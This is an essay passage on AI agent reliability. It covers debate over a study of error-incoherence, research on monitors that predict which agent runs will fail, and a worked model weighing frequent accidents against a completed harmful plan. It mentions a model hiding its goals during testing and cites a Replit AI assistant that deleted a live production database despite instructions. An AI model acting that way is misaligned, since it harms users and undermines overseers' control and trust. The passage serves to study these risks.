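The main objection is that error-incoherence measures a share of the error, not its amount. In the table, the agent that passes 90% of the time has nine times the error-incoherence of the other agent but only a ninth of its error. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a blog post, gives the example of a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Nearly all of its error is incoherent, but this doesn't show that the model won't pursue harmful goals. A broken model that always gives the same answer would have no incoherence.

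The researchers accepted some of the criticism in a reply in the comments on that post. They suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had studied, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment. The revised blog post describes the relationship between model intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and explains that the measure is meant to separate the kind of error from the amount. That is a reasonable aim, but estimating risk requires knowing both.

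Another commenter defended the study's relevance, arguing that a model with strong general skills and a wrong goal should fail in a consistent direction, as the CoinRun agents did, so scattered failures are some evidence against this kind of model. The critic replied that a model that concealed its goals during testing could look incoherent but friendly. The experiments can't settle this because Hägele and colleagues needed tasks with a known right answer, and a concealed goal might not affect a model's answers to such tasks.

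Critics also questioned the result on longer reasoning. One commenter thought it trivial, because models make more mistakes on harder tasks. But making more mistakes doesn't automatically raise error-incoherence. In the example with one test, an agent that fails more often has lower error-incoherence. Comparing attempts at the same question also addresses part of the objection. But another critic suggested that a long argument may justify more of the possible answers to a question than a short one. The answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, whichever model answered it.

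Variation isn't always a fault, either. In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy against a skilled opponent is to choose at random. If we treated one of the three moves as the right answer, a perfect player would look highly incoherent.

The study did not measure confounding, and causal confusion could produce either bias or variance. A car that brakes only when its dashboard lamp is on makes the same mistake whenever a pedestrian appears, so its error is mostly bias. The imitator with two levers picks one at random and then keeps pulling it, so its errors vary between runs but are consistent within each run. Variance can also arise without a confounder. The networks that copied the search program received as input everything that determined its next step, yet their error-incoherence still rose as they took more steps.

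Error-incoherence is also only a partial measure of predictability. If an agent fails one attempt in ten at random, an observer can accurately forecast its failure rate but not which attempts will fail. An agent that always fails in the same way may still surprise the observer the first time it fails.

### Forecasting a single run

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) studied whether an observer can tell which attempts will fail. Their paper, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, is about monitors that watch an agent at work and estimate its risk of failure. Researchers usually score such monitors by AUROC, the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

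Two programming tasks show why a monitor's high AUROC can mislead. An agent solved the first task in nine of ten runs and the second in one of ten. A monitor that ignores the runs and always rates the second task as riskier has an AUROC of 0.9. But it gives every run of the same task the same rating, so it can't predict which runs of a task will fail.

When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared runs of the same task by the same agent, monitors scored only 0.50 to 0.55 early in a run. They estimate that a monitor would need to score about 0.84 to 0.93 to make stopping doubtful runs early worthwhile. Predictions improved later in a run and were better for weaker agents. If this pattern is general, agents may become harder to monitor as they become more competent.

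Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run*, found much the same for seven recent models that repaired software. Ratings based only on how often other models failed at a repair scored 0.92, while monitors that read the agent's work scored about 0.62. Once they controlled for repair difficulty and model ability, reading the agent's work added nothing measurable. In a pilot with two older models that attempted each repair at least four times, difficulty accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between runs of the same model on the same repair for 42%.

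An agent's own confidence gives little early warning of mistakes. *Last Step Matters* (2026) studies agents on long research tasks and recommends using an agent's confidence after it finishes to decide whether to retry. This advice suits research questions, where a wrong answer does no harm until somebody acts on it. It's less useful when the agent itself takes actions such as sending money, because the harm may be done before the agent finishes.

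Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured several aspects of reliability in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 simulated customer-service tasks, five times each. The researchers scored consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent that succeeds in four of five attempts scores 0.36, the same as one that fails in four of five, because the score depends only on how often the agent gets the same result, whether that is success or failure.

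Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, even though the models became much more accurate. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, which would make their runs vary more. Hägele and colleagues also found mixed results on model size, though the two studies used different measures.

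Rabanser and colleagues define predictability as whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Recent models have become better at estimating how often they succeed, but on the general-assistant tasks they have not become noticeably better at telling which of their answers are wrong, and some of the newest are worse at it. The most recent models broke fewer rules in the customer-service tasks, and serious violations were rare. An AI system judged the violations, so the counts may contain errors.

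These studies show that individual runs of language-model agents are hard to forecast, but not that missing confounders are the reason, because none of them compares agents that have causal confusion with agents that don't.

### Ten accidents or one completed plan

In 2025, an AI assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a live production database despite instructions not to. Rabanser and colleagues cite this as a case of an agent that seemed capable in internal assessments but failed in use. They don't trace the failure to causal confusion, but it shows that an agent can do serious damage without a long plan.

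The optimistic reading gives most weight to long plans, while its critics give more weight to accidents. An invented example shows how the two might compare. Suppose a harmful plan has ten steps. A confused agent gets each step right with probability 0.5, and a more competent one with probability 0.95. Their chances of completing the plan are

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 and 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

Both agents also perform 1,000 ordinary actions. The confused agent causes an accident in 1% of them and the competent agent in 0.1%, so we should expect ten accidents from the confused agent and one from the competent agent.

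Let each accident do one unit of harm and a completed plan do *D* units, and let *q* be the probability that an agent attempts the plan at all. The expected harm is

confused agent: 10 + 0.001 × *q* × *D*

competent agent: 1 + 0.60 × *q* × *D*.

The two agents are equally dangerous when *q* × *D* is about 15. If both are certain to attempt the plan, the competent one is more dangerous when the plan would do more than about 15 times as much harm as an accident. If the chance of an attempt is one in a hundred, the plan has to be about 1,500 times as harmful, and if it is one in a million, about 15 million times. People who agree about what both agents can do may therefore still disagree about which is safer, only because they differ on how likely an agent is to try something terrible.

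*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents are benign but a few are catastrophic. Suppose one accident in a thousand does 10,000 units of harm and the rest do one unit each. The average accident then does about 11 units, which raises the break-even value of *q* × *D* from 15 to about 165. Most of the expected harm from accidents now comes from the severe ones. The confused agent has only a 1% chance of causing a severe accident in 1,000 actions, so a short trial would probably miss it.

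Permissions affect both kinds of harm. Barring both agents from deleting files or spending money might block the plan completely and prevent nine accidents in ten. The expected harm would then be 1 unit from the confused agent and 0.1 from the competent one, so the competent agent would be safer however harmful the plan was. With broad permissions, the plan is possible, and its expected harm may exceed that of the accidents. Rabanser and colleagues likewise argue that the more autonomy an agent has, the more reliable it needs to be. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a useful assistant if a person checks its work, but unacceptable if it works alone.

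If people can undo an agent's actions, accidents do less harm. With good backups, deleting a database might do only a tenth as much harm. If the same is true of every accident, the break-even value of *q* × *D* falls from 15 to 1.5, which makes the confused agent look better.

But an agent that can undo its own mistakes can try again. Suppose the confused agent can tell when a step has failed and gets up to four tries at each step. Its chance of getting a step right rises from 0.5 to 1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.94, and its chance of completing all ten steps rises from 0.001 to 0.52. That is close to the competent agent's 0.60 with one try at each step.

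Retries help only if the attempts differ. An agent whose mistakes vary from one attempt to the next will often get a step right eventually. High error-incoherence therefore gives the least protection against a harmful plan when the agent can check its results and retry.

Predictability mainly affects how much work it takes to prevent accidents. If all ten of the confused agent's accidents come from one kind of action that it performs 50 times, a person who knows this can prevent every accident by reviewing those 50 actions. If the accidents are scattered, the person has to review all 1,000 actions.

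But a consistent fault can be worse than a scattered one until somebody discovers it. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, each with a 1% chance of causing an accident a day. If the accidents are independent, the company will see about ten a day and can prepare for them. But if all the copies rely on the same misleading cue, and the cue fails on one day in a hundred, there will be no accidents on most days and 1,000 on the day it fails. The average is still ten a day, but a tester who watches for a month has about a three-in-four chance of seeing no accidents.
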